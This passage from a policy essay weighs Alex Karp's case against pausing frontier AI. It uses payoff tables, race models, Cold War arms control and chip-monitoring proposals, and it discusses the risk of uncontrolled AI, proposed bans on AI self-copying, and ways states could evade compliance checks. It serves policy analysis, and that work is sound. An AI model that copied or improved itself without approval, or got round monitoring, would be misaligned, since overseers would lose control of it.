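Chinese developers have had many such successes. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 as efficient and close to the frontier. According to Business Today's account of the Stanford report, R1 briefly matched the best American system that February. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the American leaders,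 and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at this level. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China had dozens of strong developers by late 2026. Karp was right that the West would stay ahead, but a gap of four to nine months is hard to reconcile with "much harder to build".

It is also unclear whether authoritarian government explains the remaining gap. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and DW reports that Chinese companies responded by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology. Ahmed attributes the possible widening of the gap to export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation, none of which has much to do with the rule of law. Distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattack, as the headline of The Decoder's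 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. One plausible reason is that American companies block many cyberattack requests in the public versions of their models, so anyone copying those versions sees few good examples.

China's dependence on American chips and models gives the United States an advantage that would not disappear during a pause, because export controls could stay in force while American labs paused. But this advantage is less secure than the one Karp described, because China can develop better chips without changing its constitution.

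Karp has since come close to the opposite view about using the technology. In his September 2026 conversation with the commerce secretary, he said that the United States had "an enormous advantage of production", but that Japan, South Korea and China might meet less political resistance in getting people to adopt AI. If he is right, the United States could fall behind by adopting AI slowly, even while it builds the best models. A pause on training would do little to slow adoption, since American companies and the armed forces could keep adopting existing models.

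## Whether rival states could stop together

Karp's case against a pause depends on adversaries refusing to join it. In his April 2023 Daily Telegraph interview, he told Wright that if the West had no adversaries, he would argue for a pause and might even try to "make sure people didn't build this technology". That goes further than the signatories did. His objection therefore applies to a unilateral pause, which some countries observe while others carry on, but not to a coordinated pause that all the main developers observe and can check.

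By 2026 Karp had set an easier condition. Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, reports a 12 March interview in which Karp defended the US military's freedom to use language models in war and said he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints "if we knew China and Russia and Iran wouldn't build them". In 2023 he had imagined a world in which everybody was friendly, whereas this condition required only knowing what hostile countries were doing, which inspectors can sometimes find out. He did not expect the condition to be met, and called it "a fact" that adversaries would build such products.

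Karp also said, more bluntly, that without adversaries he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely", but it is unclear when he said it. gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), an AI-generated article, quoted the remark on 13 March 2026 but credited a social media post of 28 May 2025. Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026) repeated it on 13 September, adding that people who want a pause are in effect saying that the adversary should win. Amodei had called for a slowdown the day before, so the remark looked like a reply to him, but it was at least six months old. The interview with Mathews is a more reliable guide to Karp's view in 2026.

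In the Telegraph interview, Karp said it would be "impossible for China, Russia and America to coordinate effectively" because they "don't share the same economic or political interests". He was talking about world politics in general, but his case against a pause depends on this claim, since without it he could have called for negotiations. In a talk published as The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), he similarly said that a law-based order among equals would be better "in theory", but "in this world it's us or China or Russia".

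The signatories did not want the West to stop alone either; they wanted a pause that included all key actors. But they did not explain how to bring in Chinese labs, and a moratorium imposed by one government would bind only the labs under its control. Karp was right to press them on this, though his own answer is too quick, because states with opposed interests may still want to avoid the same disaster.

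Karp might not stop even if China did. In his Senate statement of December 2023, he argued that the United States should seize its lead in military AI "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries", because AI would make its forces more effective.

### When racing pays

Suppose that the United States and China must each choose whether to stop or race, with invented payoffs. If both stop, each gets 0. A country that races alone gains 4 from its lead, and the other loses 4. If both race, neither gets ahead and each loses 1 in wasted effort and added tension. If either country races, there is also some chance of an uncontrolled AI, in which case each country loses 20, including the one that built it.

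With a 10% chance of disaster, the expected cost is 2 for each country. The American payoff comes first in each cell:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −6 | −3, −3 |

The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. Its payoff is 2 instead of 0 if China stops, and −3 instead of −6 if China races. China is in the same position, so both race and end up with −3, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get by stopping together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side can rely on the other's promise to stop unless something would leave a cheater worse off.

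With a 40% chance of disaster, the expected cost rises to 8:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −12, −4 |
| **US races** | −4, −12 | −9, −9 |

Now the United States prefers to stop if China stops, because a lead is not worth so large a risk, but it still prefers to race if China races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and chase a passing hare. Each country can stop out of self-interest if it is confident enough that the other will stop too. With these numbers, the United States should stop if it thinks China is at least 43% likely to do so.

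The first game becomes the second when the chance of disaster passes 20%, because the expected cost then exceeds the gain of 4 from racing alone. For someone who takes the disaster to be human extinction and sets its cost at 100, the threshold is 4%. Karp and pause supporters therefore disagree largely about how likely an uncontrolled AI is to harm the country that builds it, and how severe that harm would be.

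Karp's recent remarks fit the first table better. In a March 2026 interview with the technology talk show TBPN, he called AI "clearly a dangerous technology", but the danger he named was that "it will likely take your job". A government might accept job losses in return for a military lead. Tegmark's "suicide race" belongs to the second table. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, drew a similar distinction in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), arguing that people should not assume they are in an ordinary arms race if the winner may also die.

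Which table is right depends on how China would respond if the United States offered to stop and could prove that it had. China is racing now, but that doesn't settle the question, because in both tables a country races when it expects the other to. Stopping together also requires both governments to see the danger. If Washington put the risk at 40% and Beijing at 10%, Beijing would race, and Washington's best reply would be to race too.

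In the tables, a second country joining the race adds no danger, an assumption that favors Karp's position. If American racing raised the chance of disaster by more than 15 percentage points, the United States would do better to pause even while China continued.

### How carefully the leader can race

Developers also choose how much care to take, a choice that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team picks a safety level from 0 to 1, the probability that its AI will be safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

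In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*, the chance that its AI is safe. The other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s − d*, which gives it an expected payoff of roughly *s − d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Cutting safety is therefore the better choice whenever *s* is greater than *d/e*, so the leader cannot go above that level without giving the other team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of being safe under full enmity and a 60% chance with half as much enmity.

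This supports Karp up to a point, since a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But less enmity has the same effect, and Karp's "us or them" view of China implies a great deal of enmity. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Inspections could add to this danger, because inspectors may reveal how close a rival is. However, their model has no option to stop together, so it is a better guide to what might follow a failed agreement than to whether states could reach one.

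### Agreements between enemies

In his July 2023 essay, Karp quotes the economist and game theorist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about nuclear strategy, as saying that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". Karp argues that a credible threat of force is often the foundation of negotiation with an adversary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that coordination is impossible, because there is little point in negotiating if no agreement can follow. He could consistently argue for building a lead and then using it to bargain for a joint halt, but he does not propose that in the essay.

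Schelling had written about such bargains in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), where he and Morton Halperin argued that America's military relation with its potential enemies was "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides wanted to avoid a war that neither intended, to limit the cost and risk of the arms competition, and to reduce the damage if war came anyway. Schelling and Halperin treated arms control as a part of military strategy that did not require the two sides to trust or like each other.

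The Cold War gives their view a good deal of support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1972 to limit missile defences. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and each let the other's inspectors in to watch. Their economic and political interests were at least as opposed as those of the United States and China today.

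But the Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then ran a very large secret weapons programme. A sceptic could fairly expect that states might also secretly break an AI pause without inspections. Frontier AI also has far more civilian uses than a nuclear missile, so a government would give up more by stopping.

In his talk on The a16z Show, Karp said that AI companies already treat their competition with one another as zero-sum. He still urged them to agree on common rules, as Hollywood studios had done with film ratings because they feared that Washington would impose something worse. If he is right about the companies, opposed interests alone do not make coordination impossible. The comparison works less well for states, because the US government can punish a company that breaks the rules, but no higher authority can enforce an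 agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to detect the other's violations itself.

### Checking compliance

Even imperfect inspection can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the first table, a country that secretly breaks an agreement to stop gets 2 if nobody notices, and −3 if the other side finds out in time and starts racing again. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off than complying once the chance of being caught in time is above 40%. If there were no risk of disaster, the chance would have to be above 80%. So the more both governments fear the technology, the weaker the inspections can be.

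The easiest thing to check is the use of computer chips. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, usually in data centres that are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which countries would declare their large clusters of AI chips and accept continuous monitoring on site. It includes two technical ways to separate permitted work from forbidden work:

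- **Slower connections between chips.** Chips that train a large model together must exchange results constantly. Running a finished model usually takes less communication, so a limit on connections could allow a company to serve its customers but not to train a successor.
- **Limits on numerical precision.** AI systems mostly use fast, approximate arithmetic, while many scientific simulations need more exact numbers. Restricting the precision of a chip's calculations can help to separate the two.

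The draft's commentary cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its inspections of nuclear sites.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such methods, combines several layers of checks. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring devices on or beside the chips would detect forbidden work as it ran. Cryptographic proofs of training would help auditors find false declarations afterwards. Other measures would limit what a chip can do, or require an authority's approval before a training run. The whole scheme depends on first moving chips into monitored facilities.

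The main weakness of monitoring declared data centres is that cameras there cannot detect chips that a government keeps elsewhere, and the smuggling of American chips to China shows how hard chips are to track. Challenge inspections, in which one country demands access to a suspicious site, could help, but armed forces would be reluctant to open secret bases to foreigners. Training a model has also become harder to distinguish from running one. In much recent training, a model attempts large numbers of problems and learns from the results, so a good part of the work looks like ordinary use.

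A country could also get around a limit on chips by developing better algorithms, which would let it do more with the chips it has. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore also considers how to check a ban on some kinds of research. One candidate for a ban is research on decentralised training, which would make a training run easier to hide by spreading it over many sites. Researchers are harder to monitor than data centres, but they need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier. Monitoring those few people may become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because a government could then cheat with fewer human experts, although its automated researchers would still need chips.

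The military value of AI makes a joint stop harder. Karp told TBPN that American forces can work out what is happening on a battlefield before their enemies can. A government that believes this will be strongly tempted to cheat. If a lead were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of disaster would have to exceed 50% before the prisoner's dilemma became an assurance game. Checks must also catch violations quickly, because leads in AI are measured in months. If inspectors take a year to discover a violation, the violator may already have a decisive lead.

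Pause supporters had no such system ready in 2023. A six-month pause starting that spring would have had to rely mainly on companies' own reports, and it would probably have ended before governments could agree on inspections. Karp's doubts were well founded for that pause, but they apply less strongly to a slower effort that builds the checks first.

### What the governments have said and signed

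Chinese officials have often said they take the danger seriously. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to press the pause button at critical moments. That November, China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At Davos in January 2025, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

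Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in proposing limits that no AI system should cross. One would bar systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. These scientists cannot commit their government, but their proposal shows that the fear of losing control of AI extends beyond the West.

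The official statements are weak evidence that China would stop, because they are easy to make and none of them commits Beijing to halting a training run. China's stated goal is still to lead the world in AI by 2030. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which could become a place to negotiate limits but could also help China shape the rules in its favour.

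American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This shows that the two countries can coordinate on AI when they fear the same outcome. But the nuclear agreement didn't require either country to give up anything it wanted to do, and neither asked for a way to verify compliance, so a pause would be much harder to agree on.

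The United States, like China, has resisted international coordination on AI. China signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while the United States and Britain did not. That September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. Karp's prediction that the powers will not coordinate may come true partly because his own government does not want to.

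Pressure for an agreement grew in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pause supporters had lacked the means to control the speed of AI progress in 2023. Amodei's September call added to the pressure.

Only a few countries may have to agree at first. In 2023 Karp spoke of China, Russia and America, but in March 2026 he told TBPN that only the United States and China were relevant, because advanced AI was being developed and deployed there. An agreement between two governments is easier to reach and to police than one among many, though other countries would have to join before they caught up.

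On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20. Independent checks could give them some practice in verification, but nothing on Burnham's list would require any of them to stop training new models.
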